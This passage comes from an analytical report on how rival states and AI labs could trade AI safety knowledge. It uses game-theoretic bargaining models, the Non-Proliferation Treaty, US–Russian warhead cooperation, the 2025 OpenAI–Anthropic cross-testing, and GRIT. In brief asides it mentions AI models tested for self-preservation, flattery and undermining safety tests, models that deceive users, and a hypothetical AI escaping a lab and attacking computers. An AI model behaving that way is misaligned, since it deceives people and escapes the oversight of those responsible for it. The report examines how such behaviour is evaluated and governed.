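Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier, contrary to what the models in the previous section might suggest. The leader shares safety knowledge to protect itself against defeat, and it is willing to share more when defeat would be worse. With κ = 10, the same rules give a bargain at gaps of three and four. The laggard has to be further behind before it concedes, but the leader is willing to share at larger gaps.

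The value of ordinary AI progress matters too. With κ back at 4 and only α changing, the model gives roughly these results:

- If α is below 0.33, a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research even without a deal.
- Between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would keep racing, but the leader is willing to share however far ahead it is, because it wants to avoid the laggard's failures.
- Between 0.5 and 1.03, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.
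- Above 1.03, no gap works.

A designer can't easily tell which case applies, because nobody knows how to count units of AI knowledge. Two governments could easily disagree about whether the gap is two or three. Stafford and Trager don't address this measurement problem, but they suggest that a real agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. They also find that the bargain can sometimes hold when one side can't observe whether the other is complying.

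A rival that is far behind may not give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments may behave differently, but a leader that waits for its rival to give up could instead face a more reckless one.

### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. One large payment doesn't work, because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the leader keeps learning while the laggard doesn't, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens with every discovery the leader makes.

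If the laggard would drop out of a race when five units behind, the leader can stop sharing safety knowledge without consequences once the gap reaches five. At a gap of four, the laggard knows that the leader will stop sharing after the next discovery, so it may prefer to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and has no reason to share at a gap of three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start, much as a bargain with a known last round does.

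Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. After fifty discoveries, the laggard is exactly as threatening as it was at the start, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing. The knowledge the laggard receives in return for restraint also preserves its ability to punish the leader for stopping.

Cash does have some advantages. Stafford and Trager find that both kinds of deal work in some cases, but only cash works in others. If discoveries are rare, payments may last so long that the laggard doesn't mind that they will eventually stop. A widening gap also makes it less likely that an unexpected event will tempt the laggard back into the race. Knowledge is better than cash when ordinary advances come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. AI is advancing quickly, but people disagree about how far away a breakthrough is, and a government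 that expects one soon has little to gain from years of shared knowledge.

### If the leader shares only safety methods

A unit of knowledge in this model can include ways of operating a technology safely, but its value to the laggard is simply α/2 per period, as useful AI knowledge that is safe to use. Neither state can spend money on safety, although Stafford and Trager suggest that keeping the laggard out of the race would also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Some newer models come closer to representing safety help itself, such as the work on safety subsidies by Jensen and colleagues (2023) that Gan cites.

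Replacing the useful knowledge with pure safety methods would make the bargain much harder to sustain. In the worked example, a laggard that was very far behind and raced anyway would make discoveries worth 0.4 × 8.55 = 3.42 per period. After spending 1 on research and losing 0.25 to its own failures, it would net 2.17, so it needs at least that much per period to stay out. At a gap of two, it also gives up a realistic chance of winning, which raises the amount it needs to about 2.9. The shared knowledge is worth 3.08, which is just enough.

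A package of safety methods would have to be worth nearly as much. In the model, the package is worth nothing to a laggard that keeps its promise, because a state that does no research causes no failures. A real agreement would probably let the laggard keep building and using less dangerous AI, where safety methods would be useful. Their value would depend on how much AI the agreement lets the laggard run and how far behind its own safety work is. A state that already has good safety researchers might find the offer worth very little.

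Safety methods may also make racing less risky for the laggard. Suppose that, before any bargain, the leader gives the laggard methods that permanently reduce the failure rate of the laggard's research, and can then offer the original deal at a gap of two. If the methods cut that rate by more than about 30 percent, the leader no longer wants the deal, because a race against a safer laggard does it less harm. If they cut it by more than about 80 percent, the laggard would rather race too.

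At a cut just above 30 percent, each state in the resulting race loses about 0.43 per period to expected failures, compared with 0.25 under the bargain. The leader has made the laggard's research safer but has more accidents than if it had shared no safety methods and kept the deal. Stafford and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which lower risk tempts states to deploy more dangerous systems, but the practical warning is similar. Sharing safety methods before securing a promise of restraint can remove the reason for making that promise.

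Including the same methods in the deal only delays the problem. The laggard keeps every method it receives, so each transfer slightly reduces what it would lose by racing later. A deal that holds at first could fail once the laggard has accumulated enough methods.

A safety-only deal also has the same weakness as a cash deal: the leader's capabilities keep growing while the laggard's don't. As the gap widens, the leader has less need to keep the laggard out of the race, so the laggard has reason to act while the leader still needs its restraint.

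Sharing a unit of useful knowledge lowers the leader's payoff by 8.55 in the worked example, while sharing a pure safety method may barely lower it and protects the leader from the laggard's accidents. The leader is therefore less tempted to cheat by withholding a safety method. But the laggard can work this out too, and it has little reason to offer restraint in return for a method the leader would want to share even without a deal.

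### What the leader could add

The most direct remedy is for the leader to also share some useful AI knowledge, preferably older knowledge that it can give away without serious harm. This restores the original bargain, including its drawback for the leader. It would be politically difficult because the leader would be deliberately helping a rival become more capable.

Stafford and Trager briefly mention another possibility, which is to let the laggard use the leader's systems without learning how they work. The leader could withdraw this access after a breach, which it can't do with knowledge it has already shared. But the gap between them would still widen, and a laggard that came to depend on the leader's systems would have more to fear from losing them.

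The leader could also favour safety help that needs constant renewal, such as testing each new system or monitoring for new kinds of attack. A laggard that broke the deal would keep what it had learned but lose the service. This reduces the problem of safety help making it easier to race, though it doesn't give the laggard any more reason to value the service.

Perhaps the most valuable addition would be a promise about what happens after the breakthrough. If the leader could credibly promise to cut the laggard's loss from κ = 4 to 2, but only if the laggard kept the deal, the promise would be worth 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 × 19 = 1.52 per period to the laggard. That is half the value of all the knowledge in the original bargain. Adding the promise to that bargain would make the deal work even at a gap of one. But the promise would be hard to make credible, because the laggard can punish a leader that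 stops sharing during the race but may have no way to punish one that has already won.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as their real-world case. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Civilian technology corresponds to the shared knowledge in the model, and nuclear weapons correspond to the breakthrough.

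By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. In 1958, US intelligence had judged some of them capable of building a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to meet their demands. Article III now required inspectors not to hamper peaceful nuclear development. Article IV committed all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

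Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close enough to a bomb to worry them. Most of the others were far enough away that help with nuclear energy looked like a good offer. About 40 countries have had the capability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

Dane Swango, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that the United States had not really traded help with nuclear energy for membership in the nonproliferation treaty. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses his argument in a set of reviews. Washington was already helping other countries with nuclear energy and largely continued as before, and a country could stay outside the treaty and still receive help. The offer also appealed mainly to countries without nuclear technology,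 which weren't the ones most likely to build a bomb. Jane Vaynman, one of the reviewers, thinks the missing link between help and membership casts doubt on the whole logic of the trade.

The treaty's wording partly supports Swango. According to New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, the provision doesn't oblige any country to share a particular technology with a particular partner. A supplier could refuse a request and still claim to be complying, so a laggard in AI would want a much more specific promise.

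Stafford and Trager reply that the states giving up nuclear weapons insisted on the promise of nuclear help, whatever Washington intended by it. Swango also reports that these states demanded something in exchange for joining the treaty. This is good evidence that the promise helped to win signatures, but weaker evidence for the model, which requires that states held back from building weapons because they would otherwise lose the help.

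Events after 1974 fit the model better. India exploded a nuclear device that year, which made the danger of civilian assistance much more obvious. Stafford and Trager, citing Rebecca Davis Gibbons's research, report that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978 required states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive international safeguards before they could enter a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It also provided for halting exports to a country that tested a nuclear device, violated its safeguards agreements or continued weapons-related work. Swango's objection is therefore strong against the 1968 treaty but much weaker against the system that suppliers later built around it.

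Conditions of this kind work only if the recipient can't get the same help elsewhere. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell nuclear plants and facilities for enriching and reprocessing fuel to Brazil, which had not signed the treaty. Enrichment and reprocessing facilities can also produce material for bombs. Gavin and colleagues describe how the United States pressed its ally to abandon the deal. West Germany refused, but the work slowed and the two countries never fully carried out the deal. An AI leader would have a similar problem if the laggard could get the same knowledge without conditions from other countries, companies or open publications.

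Nuclear help may also have made it easier for some recipients to build a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig also finds that transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology are an important cause of proliferation.

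Others dispute how much weight these findings should carry. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and the title of *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* states the opposing view. One difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the help made no difference.

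*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) makes the main case for nuclear assistance. It uses case studies of government decisions to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the NPT and other agreements, which made it harder for them to seek weapons later. Fuhrmann's own data offer some support. Stafford and Trager note that states in the data that had joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. But states with no interest in the bomb were probably also the most willing to join.

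Both sides could be right, because help can make a weapon easier to build while the conditions attached to it make a country less willing to build one. Which effect is larger probably varies by country. A threatened state with a capable scientific base is the worst candidate for unconditional help, and the two leading rivals in AI fit that description fairly well.

The NPT is also an imperfect guide to safety transfers because its main offer was nuclear energy, which many countries wanted for its own sake. The International Atomic Energy Agency's help with preventing accidents and protecting fuel from theft was an addition to that offer, and has grown mostly in the past three decades. The treaty therefore supports bundling safety help with something more desirable, but provides little evidence that states would give up a powerful technology for safety help alone.

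The two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, also didn't make this bargain with each other. Both kept the bomb, and they cooperated to stop other countries from getting it. Many of the countries that held back were allies under a superpower's nuclear protection, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that such countries can take risks a major power would not. China has no protector that would make it safe to concede the AI race to the United States. The closest AI equivalent would be the United States and China jointly offering safety help to third countries in return for restraint.

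Ukraine's experience would make any laggard more cautious. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, describes how Ukraine sent the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory to Russia and joined the NPT. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, but broke that promise by invading. Ukraine couldn't easily get the weapons back, whereas the laggard in the sharing model always keeps enough knowledge to resume the race. A real laggard would want to keep its researchers, chips and data centres so that it could resume too, which would leave the leader worrying about a breakout.

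## Trading disclosure for disclosure

A state that is already behind may lose ground permanently if it promises restraint. Two states that exchange safety information instead can both keep building, and neither is left defenceless if the deal collapses. Such a deal should be easier to accept, but it does not slow the race.

A state that wants to cheat will probably send something real but second-rate, such as an outdated method for detecting AI models that deceive their users. A fake would be easier to catch, because the receiver can often test what it gets but can't see what its rival held back.

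### What rival steelmakers traded

Companies face a similar choice when their engineers know something a competitor would like to know. Von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) reports that American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Ten of the 11 firms sampled did so. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept accounts, but managers expected a fair return over time and dealt only with firms that had something to offer.

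The exception was Quanex, which von Hippel added to the sample because other firms had described it as unusual. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed. A leading AI developer could easily take the same view of a rival that is behind. Von Hippel relied on managers' own accounts, which he couldn't cross-check, but the accounts were detailed and very similar.

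Von Hippel explains the trading with a simple model. Two firms each hold one secret that the other lacks. A secret is worth R to a firm if its rival also has it, and R + ΔR if the rival does not. If both share, each gets 2R. If neither shares, each gets R + ΔR. If only one shares, it gets R and its rival gets 2R + ΔR.

If R is greater than ΔR, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition can sustain the exchange. With R = 4 and ΔR = 1, mutual sharing gives each firm 8, mutual secrecy gives each 5, and a firm that cheats on a cooperative rival gets 9. The grim-trigger test from the keep-or-break game gives a minimum effective discount factor of ΔR/R, or 0.25. If ΔR is greater than R, both firms prefer secrecy, so there is no bargain to make.

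The value of exclusive knowledge can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely until a competition for an important government contract approached. They then stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, and started again after the award. Competitors could normally work out the same know-how themselves, but not before the deadline. Two states would probably behave the same way if they thought one of them was about to win the AI race, except that the sharing might never resume. A sudden drop in what a rival shares could therefore mean the rival thinks the race is nearly over.

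### What changes when the secret is about safety

Von Hippel briefly mentions safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin, as a subject on which rival chemical companies can benefit from sharing widely. AI safety information could have the same property, because an accident in one state can hurt the other. Let S be the benefit to the giver from having a safer rival. Sharing then costs the giver ΔR − S, which leaves three possibilities:

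- If ΔR is less than S, a state gains by sharing even if it gets nothing back.
- If ΔR is between S and S + R, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional exchange can work. The minimum effective discount factor is (ΔR − S)/R.
- If ΔR is more than S + R, both states prefer secrecy.

With R = 4 and S = 1, a state should give away anything with an exclusive value below 1, trade anything between 1 and 5, and keep the rest. A threat to withhold something from the first group isn't credible, because carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. S can be negative if the rival would use its safer systems to race harder.

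These thresholds assume that each side notices at once when the other holds something back, which is exactly what an exchange of information makes difficult. Suppose a withheld secret comes to light at the end of the round with probability d, and otherwise never does. If discovery ends the sharing for good, and S is 0, the minimum effective discount factor becomes

ΔR / (ΔR + d(R − ΔR)).

With R = 4 and ΔR = 1, the minimum discount factor for honest sharing rises from 0.25 when cheating is certain to be discovered to 0.77 when the chance of discovery is 10 percent, and to 0.87 when it is 5 percent. The government in the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.855, would share honestly at 10 percent and cheat at 5 percent.

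### When the next idea needs a reply

Honest sharing can also last when cheating can't be detected, if each side needs the other's reply to make further progress. Economists have modelled this as a conversation between two competing firms that take turns. A firm with an idea can pass it on, keep quiet or send a worthless version. The other firm finds an improvement with probability p if it receives the real idea, and can't find one otherwise. Each improvement is worth b times as much as the one before, where b is less than 1.

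The firms compete for a fraction θ of their customers, and each has the rest to itself. If both firms have an idea, competition wipes out their profit from it on the contested customers. An idea worth 1 to a firm that keeps it is therefore worth only 1 − θ if the firm shares it. But sharing may bring back an improvement, which may lead to another, so its total expected value is

(1 − θ)(1 + pb + p²b² + …) = (1 − θ)/(1 − pb).

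Sharing is at least as good as keeping quiet when pb is at least θ, the fraction of customers the firms compete for. With p = 0.5 and b = 0.95, the firms share if they compete for at most 47.5 percent of their customers. If they compete for 30 percent, sharing is worth 1.33. If they compete for 60 percent, it is worth 0.76, so they never start sharing.

But if each firm would have had its next idea without the other's reply, honest sharing is never an equilibrium, however long the conversation might last. A firm learns that an idea it received is worthless only when it tries to use the idea after the conversation has ended, so it can't retaliate. When progress does depend on replies, a firm that sends a worthless idea loses its chance of getting an improvement back.

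A firm that knows it has the last idea will keep it, because no reply can follow. If its rival can foresee this, the rival has no reason to share the idea before it, and the exchange unravels like a bargain with a known last round. The exchange works because neither firm knows which idea will be the last. It also requires a partner both willing and able to reply. If a laggard's researchers can't improve on what they receive, the leader gets nothing back and may find it hard to tell inability from bad faith.

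For two states, θ would be close to 1 for knowledge that helps win a war, and much lower for knowledge that prevents accidents. Exchange would work best on safety problems where each side's work builds on the other's. For example, one state could design a defence against misuse of an AI model, and the other could look for ways around it. A list of finished results gives the receiver less to build on. The mechanism would also weaken if AI systems did enough of the research for each state to find the next improvement on its own.

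The same model suggests that a long-running exchange may be hard to extend to new partners. A newcomer needs everything the first two firms have worked out before it can add anything. With p = 0.5, b = 0.95 and θ = 0.1, a firm would pass on a body of six ideas to a new partner, but not a body of seven. After years of sharing, the United States and China could find it similarly hard to admit a third country.

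### What states could exchange

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of joint safety work: verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave). They ask whether work in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or create openings for sabotage. They consider verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't assess the benefits, so the first two columns of ratings below are judgements based on the reasoning above. The last column draws mainly on their analysis.

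| Information | Value to the receiver | Ease of checking | Risk of leaking capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | High if its own systems could fail in the same way | Medium: it can try to reproduce the failure, but can't count the reports it never got | Low to medium, depending on the detail |
| Evaluation methods | Medium to high | High: it can run them on its own systems | High for tests of dangerous abilities, low for many others |
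| Test results | Medium | Low without access to the system tested | Medium, because scores show how capable the system is |
| Safety techniques | High if its own safety work is behind | High: it can try them | Varies widely |
| Capability levels | Useful mainly for planning | Low: a state can bluff | Low directly, but they can change the speed of the race |

Sharing evaluation methods can be risky because they may also improve a system in ordinary use. Testers try to draw out a system's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous. One technique, telling language models to "think step by step", was useful in evaluations and also made the models considerably better at many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in sharing the software that runs evaluations, or in sharing tests for problems such as false and biased output.

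Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so the most useful reports would be about failures that never became public. Before states can trade such reports, they need a shared definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and which details to pass on. An agreed definition would also make omissions easier to punish, because a state that hid an accident that clearly met the definition couldn't explain its silence as a difference of opinion if its rival later found out.

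Test results are the hardest of the safety items to trust, because the receiver normally has to take the sender's word for them. Audits that let outsiders confirm a reported result without seeing everything behind it would help, and the two sides could develop them together. One side might secretly build in a way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the audit tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

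They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Two states could similarly limit what they disclose from AI tests by reporting only whether a system passed an agreed threshold. This would reveal less about the system's capability than a full set of scores.

### When it helps to know the rival's position

Knowing how far ahead a rival is doesn't make anyone's AI safer, but it can change how many risks each side takes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this by adding luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. A state's score, k, is still its capability minus its chosen level of safety, but a higher score now only improves its chance of winning. State i beats state j with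 probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62 percent of the time when m = 1 and 95 percent of the time when m = 6.

If both states learn each other's capability and find that they are far apart, the laggard gains less from cutting corners and the leader can be more careful. If they find that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. The second effect matters more in a decisive race, where a small advantage can settle the result. In the paper's main example, which assumes strong enmity, public knowledge of both capabilities is safer than private knowledge if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is higher.

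Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- **A large gap kept secret:** In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
- **A large gap made public:** Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted civilian technology under the NPT instead of racing.
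- **A small gap made public:** The launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to speed up a satellite programme that it had treated as a low priority. It launched its own satellite four months later.
- **A small gap kept secret:** South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases show that the model's reasoning is plausible, but they don't test it. South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons not to race, and the states that joined the NPT differed from the nuclear powers in many ways besides what they knew. The missile case also involved a lie. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race, but an announcement alone would not have been credible from a state that gains by exaggerating.

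The best time to disclose capability levels is probably early, while nobody knows which line of research will succeed. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing major results on nuclear fission when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range of uncertainty was much smaller, and the Americans and British were confident that they could build a bomb soon. Under an AI agreement, rivals could deliberately follow the same pattern, disclosing detailed results at first and only pass-or-fail results once they are close to each other and to a breakthrough. Because the switch would reveal information, they would have to agree on the conditions for it in advance.

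In the basic model, only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. If the loser's safety also matters, as seems likely with AI, each state benefits less from its own caution and so chooses less of it. This raises the risk of disaster whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

### Warhead safety between the United States and Russia

The closest precedent between rival states comes from their nuclear weapons laboratories, and it began with verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test and Soviet scientists measured an American one, each at the other's test site. Each side had to give the access it wanted to receive. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control.

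After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in early 1992. Their scientists then worked together on basic physics, and by 1994 they were also working on protecting nuclear material from theft. In December 1994, after several years of contact on less sensitive subjects, the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads.

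The later exchanges were less symmetrical than the 1988 experiment. The United States paid for much of the work on Russian nuclear security, so Russian laboratories received money and equipment as well as knowledge, while the Americans gained some confidence that Russian material was safe. The warhead agreement mainly allowed scientists to exchange information on approved subjects. It didn't require Russia to match each American disclosure with one of equal value.

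The warhead agreement lapsed in the mid-2000s, and most of the wider cooperation ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States suspended many contacts between the laboratories, and Russia declined most further American help with nuclear security. In 2016 Russia also suspended a newer agreement on nuclear research, citing US sanctions. Cooperation ended mainly because the political relationship collapsed, not because one side discovered that the other had been withholding safety information. Both sides still had an interest in preventing accidents with each other's weapons, but this wasn't enough to keep the exchange going.

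### OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, then published the results on the same day in August (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). The companies wanted to find problems that their internal tests had missed, as Zeff reports in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025). According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for excessive flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models.

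This design solves part of the checking problem, because each company ran its own tests on the other's product and didn't have to trust the other's report. But neither could test what the other hadn't released. SQ Magazine reports that the tests took place before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, and that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. A company can therefore withdraw access after a breach.

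Each company gave the other access on the condition that it received access in return, and each could see whether it was getting what it had been promised. However, the companies completed only one exchange, and it didn't commit either of them to another.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, to look for vulnerabilities and dangers. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data. A signed contract would have given each company a legal claim to the promised tests, which it apparently did not have in the 2025 exchange.

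The companies abandoned the deal for reasons that remain unknown. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, offers two possible explanations. The first is that the tester learns where its rival's model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The second is that a written warning from a rival could expose a company to heavy legal liability if it released the model anyway. Ehsan has no inside evidence for either, but the second gives a reason why a receiver might not want the information, whereas the trading models assume that it always does. A government might also prefer not to have an official warning on record, especially one that its rival could later publish.

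Both companies also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, as Stan reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). Some cooperation continues. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI is working with both competitors on steps to address safety problems.

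If two companies in the same country, with courts to enforce a contract, couldn't complete an agreement about models already on sale, two rival governments would probably find it harder. Governments do have the advantage of a larger S, because they bear more of the damage from a disaster.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their leaders agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides made the same promise, but the agreement did not include any exchange of safety information.

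The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 comes closer to disclosure. They announced a wider AI dialogue at about the same time. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement after the talks.

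These public accounts describe nothing that makes one side's disclosure depend on the other's, and neither side appears obliged to report an incident or answer questions about one. A channel without obligations can still be valuable in an emergency. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and started attacking computers in both countries, the United States would probably want to warn China even without expecting a favour in return, because it would gain more from giving the warning than from keeping the secret.

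The channel is much less likely to produce reports of embarrassing failures that stayed inside a laboratory, because reporting one harms the state immediately and gives it no assurance of getting anything back. To get such reports, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, when it must be reported and what the other side must provide in return. The New START treaty did something similar for nuclear forces by requiring regular exchanges of data. An AI version could require each side to file a report on a fixed date even if it had no incidents to declare. Failing to file would then be a visible breach, and the other side might later expose a false report.

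## Choosing the first moves and the size of each step

Two governments could agree on a form and a filing date for incident reports, and each could still send a blank form for fear of being the only one to admit a failure. One of them has to take the first real risk without knowing whether the other will follow. The size of that risk should depend on how much it trusts its rival and how badly a betrayal would hurt it.

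### Osgood's procedure

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to begin on its own. Osgood called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. It works roughly like this:

1. A state announces a small conciliatory step in advance, explains its purpose and invites a reply without demanding a particular one.
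2. It carries out the step on the promised date, whatever the rival has said, and in a form the rival can check.
3. If the rival replies, the state takes a larger step. If not, it keeps trying for a while with small steps of other kinds.
4. If the rival exploits a step, the state retaliates just enough to cancel the advantage and then returns to conciliation.

Throughout, the state keeps enough strength to defend itself. The rival chooses its own reply, so the two sides don't first have to agree on a fair trade. The leading AI developer might release a method for catching deceptive models, and the developer that is behind might answer with a frank account of an accident. GRIT is also more patient than a trigger strategy, because a suspicious rival may need to see several steps before it trusts any of them.

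Psychologists tested parts of the procedure in laboratory games, usually against a simulated opponent. In Lindskold's *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 96 people played three blocks of trials. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first block. In the middle block it either carried on as before or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation. In the last block it always cooperated with everyone, so any difference between the groups there would have to come from the middle block. Lindskold also varied whether people chose before, after or at the same time as their opponent.

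Lindskold's 1978 review found the earlier experiments broadly favourable to GRIT. People cooperated more when an opponent announced that it would cooperate and then did so, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Another experiment suggests a limit. In it, a simulated opponent first retaliated against people's penalties and then sent them a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, people cooperated more if the retaliation had equalled their own penalties than if it had been five or 20 points. The difference faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when people exploited its promises.

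These experiments measure how people respond to conciliation when they have little to lose, but they provide much less evidence about whether it is safe to make the first move.

### How small the first step should be

In the keep-or-break table, a state that keeps the bargain while its rival breaks it gets 0, only 1 less than if it had broken the bargain too. That loss is too small if the betrayal is a breakout. Suppose the exploited side gets −10 instead, and the other payoffs stay the same.

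State A has an effective discount factor of 0.855, as in the earlier example. Its rival B either follows a grim trigger or always breaks the bargain, and A doesn't know which. A can open by keeping the bargain, and then follow a grim trigger itself, or it can break the bargain from the start. The two sides can also begin with a trial round in which every payoff is a tenth as large, and move to full stakes in round two. A's total payoffs are:

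| A's opening | B follows a grim trigger | B always breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps, full stakes at once | 20.7 | −4.1 |
| Breaks, full stakes at once | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Keeps, trial round first | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| Breaks, trial round first | 6.4 | 6.0 |

At full stakes, A gains 9.8 by keeping the bargain if B is the first kind of rival and loses 11 if B is the second. A therefore needs to be at least 11/(11 + 9.8) = 53 percent confident that B follows a grim trigger. With a trial round, A gains 11.6 or loses 1.1, so it needs to be only about 9 percent confident.

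If B would have kept the bargain without a trial round, A ends up with 18.0 instead of 20.7, because the trial delays full cooperation by a round. This loss is modest in a long race, but several trial rounds could use up most of a short one.

### The cheat that waits

A rival that breaks every bargain, however small, is easy to catch, but a cleverer one would honour a small bargain to get the chance to break a large one.

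Suppose B would get 15 by cheating at full stakes, not 5. As an earlier example showed, even a state with a discount factor of 0.855 would then cheat. If B cheats in the trial round, it gets 1.5 at once and 1 in each later round, worth 7.4 in total. If it honours the trial round and cheats in round two, it gets 18.2. B therefore does better by giving up 1.2 in the trial round so that it can cheat at full stakes in the next.

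So if B keeps its promise at one tenth of the stakes, A can rule out that B always breaks its promises, but not that B is a patient cheat. If A starts out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that B follows a grim trigger, a 40 percent chance that B always breaks its promises and a 20 percent chance that B is a patient cheat, a kept promise in the trial round raises A's confidence in the grim trigger to 67 percent, which is enough to go to full stakes. If A had started with 30, 40 and 30 percent, its confidence would rise only to 50 percent, and it should hold back from full stakes.

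A bigger first step would tempt the patient cheat to act sooner, but it is so patient that it would still wait unless the trial round carried over 99 percent of the full stakes. A cheat with a discount factor of 0.6 would reveal itself if the trial round carried more than 70 percent of them. To risk a step of that size, A would need to be about 43 percent confident at the start.

### Large enough to mean something

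In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a step can reassure a suspicious rival. The step must be safe enough that a trustworthy state would take it, but risky enough that an untrustworthy one would not. Such a step exists if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

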